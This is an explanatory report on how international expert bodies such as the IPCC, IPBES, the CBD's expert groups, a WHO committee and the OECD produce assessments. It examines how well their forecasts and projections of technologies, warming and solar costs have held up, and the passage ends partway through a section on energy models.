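# How well international expert bodies have anticipated emerging technologies

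## The five bodies and how each produces its reports

International expert bodies are groups of specialists that governments set up, through an intergovernmental organisation, to advise them on the evidence about a question. Most run no experiments. They usually produce assessments, which are structured reviews of existing research that judge what scientists know and how certain they are. Governments request these reviews on technical subjects that cross borders, which often include new technologies. A health ministry writing rules on embryo editing, or an energy ministry planning for 2050, wants to know which technologies are coming and what effects they will have, and many countries lack the specialists to work that out alone.

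Five bodies, or families of bodies, have done much of this work. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) covers climate change and the technologies that might limit it. The Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES) covers the state of nature. Temporary expert groups under the Convention on Biological Diversity (CBD), a treaty with 196 member governments, study synthetic biology, roughly the design and engineering of organisms and their parts. A committee of the World Health Organization (WHO) spent two and a half years on human genome editing, meaning deliberate changes to a person's DNA. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, studies new technologies as part of economic policy. The five differ most in who writes their reports and who has to agree to them.

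### The IPCC, step by step

The World Meteorological Organization and the United Nations Environment Programme founded the IPCC in 1988. According to *64th Session of the IPCC (IPCC-64)* (2026) by Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which reports on UN environmental talks, the IPCC's task is to assess what researchers know about human-induced climate change, its potential impacts, and the options for adapting to it or limiting it. The Panel itself consists of 195 governments, whose delegates meet in plenary sessions. Volunteer scientists write the reports in three working groups, which cover physical science, impacts and adaptation, and cutting emissions. The Bureau, a group of climate specialists whom the governments elect for a single assessment cycle, sits between the governments and the authors. It includes the IPCC's chair and the co-chairs of each working group.

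Under the IPCC's founding principles, reports must be "neutral with respect to policy", though authors may deal objectively with facts that bear on particular policies. Authors can therefore set out what a given path of emissions would lead to, or what a measure would cost, but they cannot tell a government to adopt the measure.

The IPCC (2013) adopted its procedure for reports in 1999 and has amended it several times since. A report starts with a scoping meeting, which drafts an outline. Governments, observer organisations and Bureau members nominate participants, and the Bureau of the relevant working group selects them, considering expertise, geography, gender, a mix of new and experienced participants, and the inclusion of people who will use the report, such as government officials. The Panel then decides whether to commission the report and agrees its scope, outline, schedule and budget.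 Governments therefore agree the outline before the authors start writing. *Governmental approval*, a scholarly chapter on the process, describes these talks as a struggle over the narrative of the reports, but notes that the outline still leaves authors much leeway within each topic.

Governments, observer organisations and the Bureaux then nominate authors, and the working group's Bureau chooses from these nominees and from other experts known for their publications. Each chapter has coordinating lead authors, who run it, and lead authors, who write its sections. They can bring in contributing authors for particular points. Each team should reflect a range of scientific views and regions, with at least one author, and normally two or more, from developing countries. Since 2011 the IPCC has also required authors to disclose conflicts of interest. Some of these rules are still unclear after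 three decades. A paper that the secretariat of the IPCC (2026) prepared for a review of the rules lists, among the points needing attention, whether the working group Bureaux or the IPCC Bureau as a whole is responsible for the final choice of authors.

The authors then write from the published literature, chiefly peer-reviewed work, and may use other material only under set conditions. They have to use an agreed vocabulary for uncertainty, based on the strength of the evidence and the level of agreement among researchers, and they have to describe competing views that have significant scientific support. Drafting and review alternate:

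1. Outside experts review the first draft. They normally get eight weeks and never fewer than six, unless the Panel decides otherwise.
2. Governments and experts review the second draft together, for at least eight weeks. Each government sends one integrated set of comments.
3. The authors prepare a final draft, while two to four review editors per chapter, who have had no part in writing it, oversee the handling of comments.
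4. Governments comment in writing once more, this time only on the summary.

Drafts stay confidential until the Panel has accepted the report. After that the IPCC publishes the drafts, the comments and the authors' replies.

That summary is the Summary for Policymakers, the short document at the front of each volume and the part that most officials read. The working group's co-chairs are responsible for drafting it alongside the main report. Government delegates then discuss and approve it line by line at a plenary session of the working group, with authors present to check the wording against the chapters. Delegates can and do change how a finding reads, but the result has to remain consistent with the full report.

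The IPCC uses three words for three degrees of government consent. "Approval" means line-by-line agreement, and applies to summaries. "Adoption" means section-by-section agreement, and applies mainly to the longer part of the synthesis report, the volume that draws together the work of the three working groups. "Acceptance" means that governments regard a text as comprehensive, objective and balanced without having gone through it line by line. Governments only accept the chapters, and the cover of each full volume must state that they have accepted it "but not approved in detail". The lead authors remain responsible for the chapters and may still have to edit them afterwards, since the rules allow changes to make them consistent with the approved summary.

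Once a working group has approved its summary, the full Panel cannot alter it and can only note substantial disagreements and accept the document. The synthesis report follows at the end of the cycle. Its summary, which runs five to ten pages, also goes through line-by-line approval, and the rules set aside five to seven working days for that session.

The IPCC completed its six assessments in 1990, 1995, 2001, 2007, 2014 and 2023, so the gap between them has grown from five years to nine. The seventh cycle began in July 2023 with the election of a new Bureau, but by late 2026 the IPCC still had not agreed on a timetable for its main reports. According to *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026), a report for the advocacy group Third World Network, authors were selected in August 2025. The report sets out four candidate schedules, under which the last of the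 three working group reports would be ready between September 2028 and July 2029.

Some governments want all three reports finished in time for the next global stocktake, the five-yearly review of progress under the Paris climate agreement, which concludes in 2028. Others, including India and Saudi Arabia, argue that a compressed schedule would shut out scientists and officials from developing countries. The Panel's seven-year cycle has long been out of step with the stocktake. In 2017 the Panel considered shortening the cycle to five years, extending it to ten with an interim update, or keeping it at seven and issuing special reports in between, but could not agree on any of these options.

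The Panel also controls the budget, and in 2026 disputes over the budget and the timetable overlapped. The October session in Addis Ababa ended without a timetable or a budget for 2027. Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reports that governments agreed the budget at a resumed online session on 4 December and put off the timetable until a meeting in Singapore in March.

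Special reports on single subjects follow the same steps on a shorter schedule. The sixth cycle produced three, including the 2018 report on global warming of 1.5°C.

### IPBES, a close relative

The IPCC has been widely imitated. INGSA (2023), a network for people who give scientific advice to governments, says the IPCC's success led to the creation of IPBES in 2012 and to calls for a similar body on antimicrobial resistance. Governments have since set up panels on AI too.

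IPBES follows most of the IPCC's procedures. Member governments meet in a plenary, which chooses the subjects, agrees the scope of each assessment and sets the budget. Governments and other organisations nominate experts, and a standing group of scientists, the Multidisciplinary Expert Panel, selects the authors from among them. Experts and governments review the drafts. The plenary then approves the Summary for Policymakers line by line and accepts the chapters as a whole. Like the IPCC, IPBES aims to inform policy without prescribing it.

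The main difference is that IPBES has no repeating series of full assessments. It builds its work programme from requests by governments and treaty bodies, including the CBD's, so one assessment may cover pollinators and another invasive species. After scoping, a standard assessment takes about three years from the start of writing to the plenary's approval.

### One cycle under the biodiversity convention

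The CBD works quite differently, because its experts advise the parties to a treaty. Governments opened the convention for signature at the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, and it took effect at the end of 1993. Its aims are to conserve biological diversity, use it sustainably, and share the benefits from genetic resources fairly. Article 8(g) obliges governments to manage the risks of modified organisms. *International synthetic biology policy developments and implications for global biodiversity goals* (2025), a review by staff of the chemical company BASF, traces the convention's synthetic biology programme, now more than ten years old, to that article.

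Three bodies handle the work. The Conference of the Parties (COP), the meeting of all member governments, convenes every two years and takes the decisions. The Subsidiary Body on Scientific, Technical and Technological Advice (SBSTTA) was created under Article 25 of the convention to provide assessments and answer the COP's questions (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Summary report, 27 July*, 2026). Despite its name, SBSTTA is a meeting of government delegates, who negotiate its recommendations much like any other diplomatic text. The people with laboratory or field expertise sit mostly in an Ad Hoc Technical Expert Group (AHTEG), a temporary group set up at the COP's request. Governments and organisations nominate its members, and the convention's secretariat chooses among them in consultation with SBSTTA's bureau.

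The 2022–2024 cycle illustrates how the parts fit together. It began in December 2022, when the fifteenth COP, meeting in Montreal, passed decision 15/31. The decision set up one round of horizon scanning, a systematic search for early signs of developments that may matter later. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Synthetic biology* (2024), a paper by the secretariat, sets out the mandate. The COP told the new expert group to review the information from the scan, pick out and rank the important trends, identify what training and technology poorer countries needed, report to SBSTTA, and recommend issues for the COP to consider further. The COP also invited governments, indigenous peoples and other organisations to send in information, and asked for open online discussions.

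The group met in July 2023 to settle its method. It worked from a list of 54 trends and issues that the secretariat had compiled, and its members added three more. The secretariat cut these to a shortlist of 37. The group combined members' individual scores to reduce the shortlist to 17 priorities in October, and it marked five of them for detailed assessment. It assessed those five at its second and last in-person meeting, which ended on 2 February 2024, but did not have time to assess the other twelve.

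The group's findings then went to SBSTTA, which met in Nairobi in May 2024. The secretariat had prepared a document with the group's results in annexes and suggested steps for the delegates, such as endorsing the results or adopting the group's recommendations. The delegates did not have to do either. SBSTTA drafts a decision for the next COP, and delegates put any wording they cannot agree on in square brackets. The sixteenth COP took up the matter in Cali, Colombia, in October and November 2024, not quite two years after the mandate.

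The next round followed the same path. In Nairobi in the summer of 2026, SBSTTA and the subsidiary body on implementation both sent recommendations on synthetic biology to the seventeenth COP. The COP adopted a decision on the subject in Yerevan before it closed on 31 October, according to the Convention on Biological Diversity's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026).

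So the experts give their own views only in the AHTEG report. The text with the convention's authority is the COP's decision, which governments write and, in practice, adopt by consensus.

### The WHO committee and the OECD

No government negotiated the text written by the WHO's experts. In December 2018, weeks after a Chinese scientist announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited, the WHO set up an expert committee to advise it on global standards for governing human genome editing. According to the WHO's *Human genome editing*, the committee was to examine the scientific, ethical, social and legal challenges of every kind of human genome editing, including somatic editing, which affects only the patient, and heritable editing, which passes to later generations.

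The WHO's Director-General appointed the members, who reported to him. They came from several disciplines and served as individuals, without instructions from their countries. They could recommend rules and institutions but not create them. In July 2021 the WHO published a set of recommendations, a framework for governance, and a short position paper summarising both. The framework offers values, principles and tools for institutions and governments to adapt, and works through seven scenarios to show how they might apply. The work took a little over two and a half years, and the WHO set no date for a second edition.

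The OECD, by contrast, has much of its expertise in-house. It was founded in 1961 and now has 38 member countries. Its permanent secretariat in Paris collects data and writes most of the studies. The secretariat answers to committees of officials from the member states, each covering a field such as science policy or digital policy. A committee agrees a programme of work, usually for two years at a time, comments on drafts and decides whether to release them. It may also bring in groups of outside experts. Some working papers appear under their authors' names with a notice that the views are not those of the member countries, so an OECD document can represent anything from one economist's opinion to the agreement of every member.

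The Recommendation is at the top of that range, a formal text that a committee prepares and the OECD Council adopts by consensus. All member countries sit on the Council. A Recommendation has no legal force, but members are expected to do their best to follow it. Unlike the IPCC, the OECD may recommend policies to governments, and doing so is a large part of its purpose.

| Body | Main product | Cycle length | Author of the text | Approver of the text |
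|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC | Assessment in three volumes and a synthesis, each with a Summary for Policymakers | 5 to 9 years between assessments | Volunteer scientists | Governments: summaries line by line, chapters as a whole |
| IPBES | Assessments of single subjects or of nature worldwide | About 3 years each | Volunteer experts | Governments, as at the IPCC |
| CBD expert groups | AHTEG report, leading to a COP decision | About 2 years | AHTEG for the report, delegates for the decision | COP for the decision |
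| WHO committee | Recommendations and a governance framework | One-off, 2018 to 2021 | Committee members | No approval by governments; the committee reported to the Director-General |
| OECD | Studies and Recommendations | None fixed; two-year work programmes | Secretariat staff, with committees | Committees for most studies, Council for Recommendations |

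## What counts as anticipating a technology

International expert bodies make different kinds of statements about the future, and events can prove only some of them wrong. To judge whether a panel anticipated a technology, a reader first has to identify which kind of statement it made.

### Five kinds of statement

Suppose a laboratory has engineered a soil bacterium that supplies wheat with nitrogen, so farmers need less fertiliser, and in 2027 governments ask a panel what will come of it. The panel could answer with a forecast, which is a statement that something will happen by a given date, or of the probability that it will. "At least one country will license the bacterium for sale by the end of 2033" is a forecast, and it is wrong if 2033 ends without a licence. If the panel instead gives a 70% chance of a licence, neither outcome would prove it wrong. Readers would need a few dozen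 of the panel's 70% forecasts to check whether about seven in ten came true.

A conditional projection is a statement of what follows if stated assumptions hold. The panel might calculate that farmers will use the bacterium on a fifth of the world's wheat land by 2045 if its price falls by 10% a year and fertiliser subsidies stay as they are. Suppose the true figure is 2%. If the price and subsidies were as assumed, the projection was wrong. But if governments doubled the subsidies, the 2% is little evidence of how good the calculation was.

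A scenario is one internally consistent account of a possible future, with no probability attached. The panel could describe a 2045 in which two companies own the bacterium and small farmers cannot afford it. The scenario would not be refuted if 2045 turned out differently. A scenario fails if its parts contradict one another, and a set of scenarios fails if it leaves out the kind of future that occurs. Readers tend to treat scenarios as forecasts anyway, sometimes with good reason. The American futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener wrote in *The Year 2000* (1967) that they were not trying to predict any particular aspect of the future. But Muehlhauser (2016) points out in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* that the book contains hundreds of statements that read most naturally as predictions.

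A horizon scan lists early signs worth watching. Including a development means only that the panel thinks it is plausible, could matter, and has been noticed by few people in the field. For *A 2026 horizon scan for biodiversity conservation in South Africa* (Seymour, Tolley and colleagues, 2026), fourteen specialists proposed 51 issues and scored them, giving low marks to familiar or unlikely ones and high marks to unknown ones or those about to intensify. After a day of debate and a second round of scoring, ten remained. A scan goes wrong if it omits something that became important, if most of its entries come to nothing, or if everyone already knew about them.

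Finally, the panel could issue a precautionary recommendation, which is advice to act against a possible harm before the evidence is conclusive. For example, it could advise governments to allow no field releases until researchers have run trials to check whether the new genes pass to wild bacteria. This contains no prediction, so the advice could still have been sound if the trials found no gene transfer. It would have been bad advice only if the evidence available in 2027 made the harm too unlikely, or too small, to justify waiting.

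### Five tests

Lead time is the interval between a body's first specific warning and the event or decision it concerns, so it depends heavily on what counts as the first warning. Gracia (2026), in *Sealed bets on emerging research topics*, ran a program that searches medical papers for rising topics. It dated the rise of the hepatitis C drug sofosbuvir to July 2011, 29 months before US regulators approved the drug. Other reasonable ways of choosing the starting date gave leads as short as seven months.

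A statement is more specific the more it rules out. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, contrasts a 1977 forecast that American cars would average 27 to 29 miles per gallon in 2000, which anyone can check, with a 1964 forecast that "reliable" weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988. The 1964 forecast is hard to check because nobody had settled how accurate a weather forecast must be to count as reliable. This matters especially for official bodies because Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, found that forecasts from government documents needed more interpretation than others, though they came true about as often.

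Completeness covers both misses, where a technology arrived without being predicted, and false alarms, where a predicted technology did not arrive. Gracia cites a rare test that measured both. Khanbayov and Kurban set their criteria for spotting emerging topics using data from 2017 to 2021, then tested them on data from 2023 to 2025. Of the topics they flagged, 27% took off and the rest were false alarms. That is twice the rate expected by chance, since only 13.5% of all topics took off. They flagged 63% of the topics that took off. Most studies give no figure for misses.

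Uptake is what governments do with a body's findings. It is separate from accuracy, and some people rank it higher. The National Academies' *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) argues that a forecast can succeed without being accurate. Uptake is also hard to establish, because governments often have their own reasons for doing what a panel advised. *PD155 RedETS Horizon Scanning* (Puñal-Riobóo, López-Loureiro and colleagues, 2025) looked for traceable decisions after Spain's scan of new health technologies, which flagged 338 of them between 2016 and 2023. In a preliminary analysis, 31% of those from the main sources received a full official assessment three years after being flagged. The paper does not report how many of the technologies Spain assessed had never appeared in the scan.

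The remaining test is calibration, which is how closely the confidence a body states matches how often its statements prove true. The test does not apply to a body that never states its confidence.

### Calibrated language and the Brier score

IPCC authors have to use agreed terms for probability. "Virtually certain" means 99–100%, "very likely" 90–100%, "likely" 66–100%, "about as likely as not" 33–66%, "unlikely" 0–33%, "very unlikely" 0–10% and "exceptionally unlikely" 0–1%. The ranges overlap, so a "likely" finding may be close to certain. A separate scale for evidence and agreement runs from very low to very high confidence, and "high confidence" has no percentage attached. In a conditional projection, "likely" applies only to the result given the assumptions, which may themselves be unlikely.

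Out of a hundred findings that authors call "likely", at least 66 should prove true. If only 50 do, the authors were overconfident. If 98 do, they used the scale correctly but could have expressed more confidence to governments.

The Brier score turns a set of probability forecasts into one number. For each forecast, take the stated probability *p* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Square the difference, then average over all *N* forecasts:

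Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ(*p* − *o*)²

Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Suppose the panel gives probabilities that five farm technologies will be on sale by 2033.

| Technology | Stated probability | On sale by 2033? | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | Yes (1) | 0.01 |
| B | 0.7 | Yes (1) | 0.09 |
| C | 0.7 | No (0) | 0.49 |
| D | 0.2 | No (0) | 0.04 |
| E | 0.1 | No (0) | 0.01 |

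The errors add up to 0.64, which gives a score of 0.128. Someone who answered 50% every time would score 0.25. A panel that gave A, B and C a 100% chance of arriving and D and E a 0% chance would score 0.2, because its one mistake adds 1 to the total error.

A panel that gave all five technologies a 40% chance would be perfectly calibrated, since two of them arrived, but its Brier score would be 0.24, barely better than the 0.25 it would get by giving each a 50% chance. This is because the Brier score also rewards telling likely cases from unlikely ones. Verbal scales are awkward to score this way because the penalty depends on the probability assigned to each word. When an event rated "likely" doesn't happen, the penalty is 0.44 if "likely" meant 66% and 1 if it meant 100%.

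### Four hard cases

Suppose the panel warns that the bacterium's genes will spread to wild bacteria within ten years of the bacterium going on sale. Governments restrict sales, and the genes do not spread. Vanston, a forecasting consultant, holds that the best forecasts often fail to come true because decision makers act on them. He is right, but any forecaster who gets something wrong can use this as an excuse. It seems fairest to read the warning as a forecast of what would happen if nobody acted, and then to look for evidence to test it, such as what happened in a country that allowed sales. If no government acted and the genes still did not spread, the warning was a false alarm.

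*PD156 Scanning The Right Horizons* (Ng, Ju and colleagues, 2025) reports that Singapore's health agency identified 1,703 new medical technologies between 2020 and 2023, and a list that long is bound to include some that matter. It makes more sense to score only the items that experts selected. For the CBD's group, those are its 17 priorities, not the 54 trends it began with. The score then has to be compared with chance, and the choice of comparison can make almost any list look good.

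Gracia counted a medical topic as a success if its yearly number of papers tripled within three years and reached 100. Over six years of twenty-topic lists, random draws from all topics averaged 1.8 successes in 120 picks, while random draws from the program's pool of candidates averaged 26.7. So a list drawn from that pool could have about fifteen times as many successes as one drawn from all topics, with no skill in the final choice.

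The program itself scored 85, but Gracia sells the program's lists and developed it knowing which topics had succeeded. The first real test, on lists that Gracia has already sealed, comes in 2029. For comparison, Gracia also tested the topics that eight research funders had named in the most grants. These succeeded 20.8% to 35.8% of the time, against 22.3% for chance, although funders are not trying to pick the topics with the most papers.

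A correct warning that nobody used meets the criteria for lead time and specificity but not for uptake. The National Academies observe that useful data existed before Pearl Harbor and the September 11 attacks, and might have averted both if someone had acted on it. Whether the lack of uptake counts against the people who gave a warning depends on how clearly that warning stood out from their others at the time.

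The last case is a projection whose assumptions failed. An assessor can rerun the model with the prices and subsidies that occurred. If the new result matches the outcome, the panel understood the system but had bad inputs. Whether to blame the panel for those inputs depends on where they came from. It could hardly have known that governments would double a subsidy. But if the panel itself assumed that prices would fall 10% a year, it was in effect making a forecast. The question of blame is especially important for the cost of solar power.

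### How often technology forecasts come true

Technology forecasts have usually been inaccurate. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, found that fewer than half of the predictions Americans made in those years had come true or were on the way, and that experts did hardly better than anyone else. Albright (2002), in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, asked eight judges to rate 100 innovations that the futurists Kahn and Wiener had called very likely by 2000. The judges found that about 45% had arrived by then. Muehlhauser reads Kahn and Wiener as having expected 90 to 95 of them, which would make them far too confident.

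Fye and colleagues used a stricter rule that takes timing into account. A forecast succeeds if the event happens within 30% of the forecast's length on either side of the predicted year, so a ten-year forecast for 2000 succeeds if the event falls between 1997 and 2003. Carie Mullins, a coauthor, has since applied the method twice more. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), her 2012 study for the US Defense Department checked 1,055 forecasts and again found that shorter forecasts and those based on numerical trends did better. Her *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018) covered forecasts of ten years or more. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) is the outlier, and scored forecasts from the 1990s about warfare in 2020.

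| Study | Technology forecasts checked | Share right |
|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 | About 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | 310 | 38–39% up to 10 years ahead, 14% beyond |
| Mullins (2018) | 128 | 37% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 | 76% |

Much of the gap between Kott and Perconti's results and everyone else's comes from the scoring. They gave partial credit, and they counted a technology as available if a tested system existed in any advanced country by 2020, no matter how early it had arrived. They also deleted the forecasters' caveats, and all ten assessors were Army employees. The forecasts they scored averaged 87% for sensing, computing and communications and 65% for weapons, vehicles and armour. Albright similarly found that about 80% of forecasts about computers and communications were right, but under half of those in other fields. So a panel that assesses software should probably be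 held to a higher standard than one that assesses organisms.

Mullins's 2018 study bears most directly on expert bodies because it covers two of them. In the OECD's *Facing the Future* (1979), 19 of 76 forecasts (25%) were correct. In the IPCC's first assessment (1990), 4 of 15 were correct, which is 27%, not the 6.7% Mullins prints. These figures cover all subjects, including the economy, where forecasts were least accurate. Mullins lists scenarios among the methods of both reports, so some of the failures may be conditional statements that she scored as forecasts.

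Her main finding, that every method beats an uninformed guess, is weaker than it sounds. She put the success rate of a random guess at 21%. Expert opinion scored 17%, and the test showed only that this was not significantly worse. All but one of those expert forecasts came from a single 1964 RAND Corporation report, so they are weak evidence about expert panels in general. Muehlhauser, whose employer commissioned the study, found its random-guess comparison unconvincing.

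It is also unclear how fast accuracy falls as the forecast period lengthens. Fye and colleagues found that it dropped sharply beyond ten years, while Mullins found no difference between forecasts of ten years and those of more than twenty. The 30% rule may partly explain the disagreement, since it allows a thirty-year forecast an eighteen-year window.

*Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (2026) tested models that estimate the chance of a technical advance in a given year, using 2,393 predictions per model for 2005 to 2023. Adding twenty indicators about products to four measures of past progress made the forecasts worse in most years. The advances that the enlarged model rated most probable happened less often than it predicted.

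The only comparable figure for horizon scans is more favourable. Seymour and colleagues report that, of 15 issues in the first global conservation scan in 2009, five had become major a decade later and six more had grown in importance. The scan's own organisers made that judgement, without comparing the result with chance or counting the issues they had missed.

Roughly 35% to 45% of dated technology forecasts typically turn out right, so a panel has to do clearly better than that on claims of similar difficulty to earn credit for foresight.

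### Hindsight and the choice of cases

Forecasters who score their own predictions report high accuracy. Hines, a futurist, put his own and his colleagues' accuracy at about 67%, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil claimed 78% for himself. Easy predictions also raise scores. Luu, who reviewed the records of several well-known forecasters, gave the economist Bryan Caplan 100%, but most of Caplan's predictions were very conservative.

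The choice of cases can determine the result. Muehlhauser complains that writers who believe in long-range forecasting list a few prescient examples, while sceptics list a few disasters. Someone who starts with a famous surprise, such as the birth of gene-edited twins, and looks back for warnings will find misses but no false alarms. Someone who starts with a panel's best-known warning will overlook the developments that panels failed to foresee. Vague statements can't be scored, so published hit rates describe the clearest forecasts rather than typical ones.

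Knowing the outcome also makes an old, loose sentence look more precise than it was. Gracia measured a related effect. Choosing the best combination of search methods after seeing the results gave 88 successes, while the same procedure run blind gave 82. To guard against this, Gracia proposes fixing the list, the rule for success and the comparison with chance before anyone knows the outcome. In a survey of public sources in September 2026, Gracia found no public foresight programme that had published a verdict on its own past lists. Anyone judging expert bodies therefore has to do so in hindsight, and the best substitute for criteria fixed in advance is to consider everything a body said on a subject before the event, including what did not come true.

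## Conditional projections: the IPCC on warming and on solar power

Almost everything the IPCC publishes about the future is a conditional projection. Climate scientists calculate how much the planet would warm if emissions followed a given path, and energy modellers calculate which power plants, cars and fuels the world would use if it kept emissions under a given limit. The warming projections have held up well since the first report in 1990. The energy models behind the IPCC's scenarios were much less accurate on solar power, whose cost fell more than twice as fast as any of them projected.

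### Warming and sea level

A temperature projection can go wrong because the model's physics is wrong, or because people emit more or less than the modellers assumed. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) separates these two sources of error. It covers 17 projections published between 1970 and 2001, 14 from research papers and three from the IPCC's first three assessments. It compares each one with the temperatures measured after its publication, up to 2017 at the latest.

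The first test covered only the warming trend. A projection passed if the 95% confidence interval for the gap between projected and measured warming included zero. Ten of the 17 passed, four projected too much warming, and three projected too little.

The second test corrected for emissions. Greenhouse gases trap energy, and climate scientists measure the extra energy as radiative forcing, in watts per square metre. Hausfather and colleagues worked out how much each model warmed for a given forcing, then multiplied by 3.7, the forcing that comes from doubling the carbon dioxide in the air:

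Implied warming per doubling of CO₂ = 3.7 × (change in temperature ÷ change in forcing)

A model that warms by half a degree for each extra watt gives 1.85°C whether its emissions grow quickly or slowly, so researchers can compare it with the real climate even if its emissions were wrong. Fourteen of the 17 passed this test. The middle scenario that the NASA scientist James Hansen published in 1988 failed the first test but passed this one. It overstated later warming by about 54%. Hansen's team had assumed too much methane and halocarbons (a group of industrial gases), but its model responded to forcing much as the real climate did.

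All three IPCC projections passed both tests. Hausfather and colleagues also gave each projection a skill score, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than assuming no change. They scored the 2007 report separately because it had only ten years of data.

| IPCC assessment | Years checked | Skill on warming | Skill after correcting for forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (1990) | 1990–2017 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
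| Second (1995) | 1995–2017 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| Third (2001) | 2001–2017 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Fourth (2007) | 2007–2017 | 0.56 | 0.60 |

The pass mark was fairly lenient. The 1990 report projected forcing to grow 55% faster than it actually did, and its uncorrected projection still passed. The scores for 2001 are too uncertain to be of much use. The average score was 0.69 both before and after the correction, partly because some of the earliest models had been right by luck, with errors that offset each other. These models left out every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, which made warming too slow, and ignored the time the oceans take to heat up, which made it too fast.

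Gavin Schmidt, a co-author of the study, directs the NASA institute that produced Hansen's projections, but the team published its code and data. The errors also fell in both directions, as one would hope from models without a built-in bias.

The IPCC's sea-level projection was also close. Its second assessment, published in 1996, gave almost 8 centimetres as the most likely rise over the next thirty years. The actual rise was about 9, according to Tulane University's *Study finds sea-level projections from the 1990s were spot on* (2025), a summary of research by Törnqvist, Dangendorf and colleagues. But the IPCC underestimated the water from melting ice sheets by more than 2 centimetres, so it must have overestimated other sources by about one. Researchers knew little at the time about how warm ocean water could destabilise the Antarctic ice sheet from below. Ice sheets could also add far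 more by 2100, so the accuracy of the total is less reassuring for coastal planners than it seems.

### Why readers took RCP8.5 for a forecast

Correcting for emissions is a fair way to judge a climate model, but a government deciding how high to build a sea wall needs to know how much warming will happen, and that depends on emissions. The IPCC therefore reports results for several emissions scenarios. The most disputed is RCP8.5, one of four that scientists published around 2011 for climate modellers to share. It is named after its radiative forcing in 2100, 8.5 watts per square metre. In this scenario governments have no climate policy, carbon dioxide emissions triple by 2100 and coal use rises fivefold. The IPCC's 2013 report projected about 4.3°C of warming by the end of the century under RCP8.5.

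RCP8.5 was at roughly the 90th percentile of the no-policy scenarios available at the time (Hausfather, Peters and Forster, *On the death of RCP8.5*, 2026). Detlef van Vuuren, who has led much of the work on scenarios, says it has "never been a likely outcome" (McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather, *Factcheck*, 2026). Yet many researchers called it "business as usual", which made it sound like what would happen if nobody acted.

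Hausfather, Peters and Forster attribute this partly to poor communication between the energy modellers who write scenarios and the climate scientists who use them. Timing must also have contributed, because global emissions had grown by 30% in the decade before 2011, coal use had grown by nearly 50%, and real emissions roughly followed the RCP8.5 curve until the early 2010s. The scenarios also came without probabilities, so users could not tell from them that RCP8.5 was unlikely.

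Emissions growth then flattened, and over the past decade emissions have stayed closest to RCP4.5, one of the two middle scenarios. So the scenarios included a path close to the real one, and the failure was in how people used them. Critics had objected to that use since at least 2017, when Ritchie and Dowlatabadi argued that a fivefold rise in coal use was exceptionally unlikely.

The scenarios for the next IPCC assessment no longer include that future. They come from a project that supplies common scenarios to climate modelling groups around the world. Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) set them out in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* and judge that emissions as high as those in SSP5-8.5, the successor to RCP8.5, "have become implausible". They cite the falling cost of renewables, the spread of climate policy and recent emissions. Hausfather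 (2026), in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, ran the old and new sets through the same simple climate model and found that the highest scenario now reaches 3.3°C in 2100, compared with 4.7°C for SSP5-8.5. Pielke, an American political scientist and a prominent critic of RCP8.5, calculates that total emissions in the top scenario have fallen by more than half.

To prevent another misreading, the modellers gave the seven scenarios plain names, from "High" to "Low-to-negative", and included none without climate policy. In "High", governments roll back existing policies, and in "Medium", policies stay as they stood in 2025. Van Vuuren and colleagues still decline to assign probabilities, because they consider the necessary judgements too subjective, and they warn against reading "Medium" as the most likely case. Many readers will probably do so anyway, because it is the scenario in which governments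 keep their current policies.

In May 2026 President Trump announced that the UN's top climate committee had admitted its projections were wrong. The IPCC replied that it doesn't run models or own scenarios and only assesses published research. This describes its procedure accurately but understates its role in the scenarios. According to RealClimate (2026), a blog by climate scientists, the high-end scenarios go back to 2007, when the IPCC wanted a set that spanned the published range. Its 2021 report used SSP5-8.5 as one of five illustrative scenarios.

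Researchers also disagree about how much of the drop from 4.7°C reflects real progress. The gap between RCP8.5 and the warming expected under current policies is about 1.7°C. Hausfather, Peters and Forster credit policy and technology with roughly 0.7°C of it, measuring from the average no-policy scenario of about 3.5°C instead of the most extreme one. They acknowledge that nobody can know where the world was really heading. Their estimate is reasonable, and it implies that more than half of the apparent improvement came from measuring against a scenario that was never likely.

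Accounts of the change consistently list cheap renewables among its causes. Utrecht University's *New global emission scenarios* (2026) reports that renewable energy grew much faster than energy models had projected, because its costs fell.

### How a model decides what solar power will cost

Emissions scenarios come from integrated assessment models, computer models that link the economy, energy, land and climate. A modeller enters assumptions about population and economic growth, a list of energy technologies and, usually, a limit on emissions. The model then searches for the path that gives people the most to consume over the century while staying within the limit. In practice this means it favours whatever is cheapest, so the future it produces for solar power depends heavily on a few settings:

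- the starting cost, usually taken from a recent year
- the learning rate, which is the percentage by which the cost falls each time the world's total installed capacity doubles (some models simply fix a yearly fall instead)
- the floor cost, a level below which the model never lets the cost go
- the growth cap, a limit on how fast solar can expand or on how much of the electricity supply it can provide

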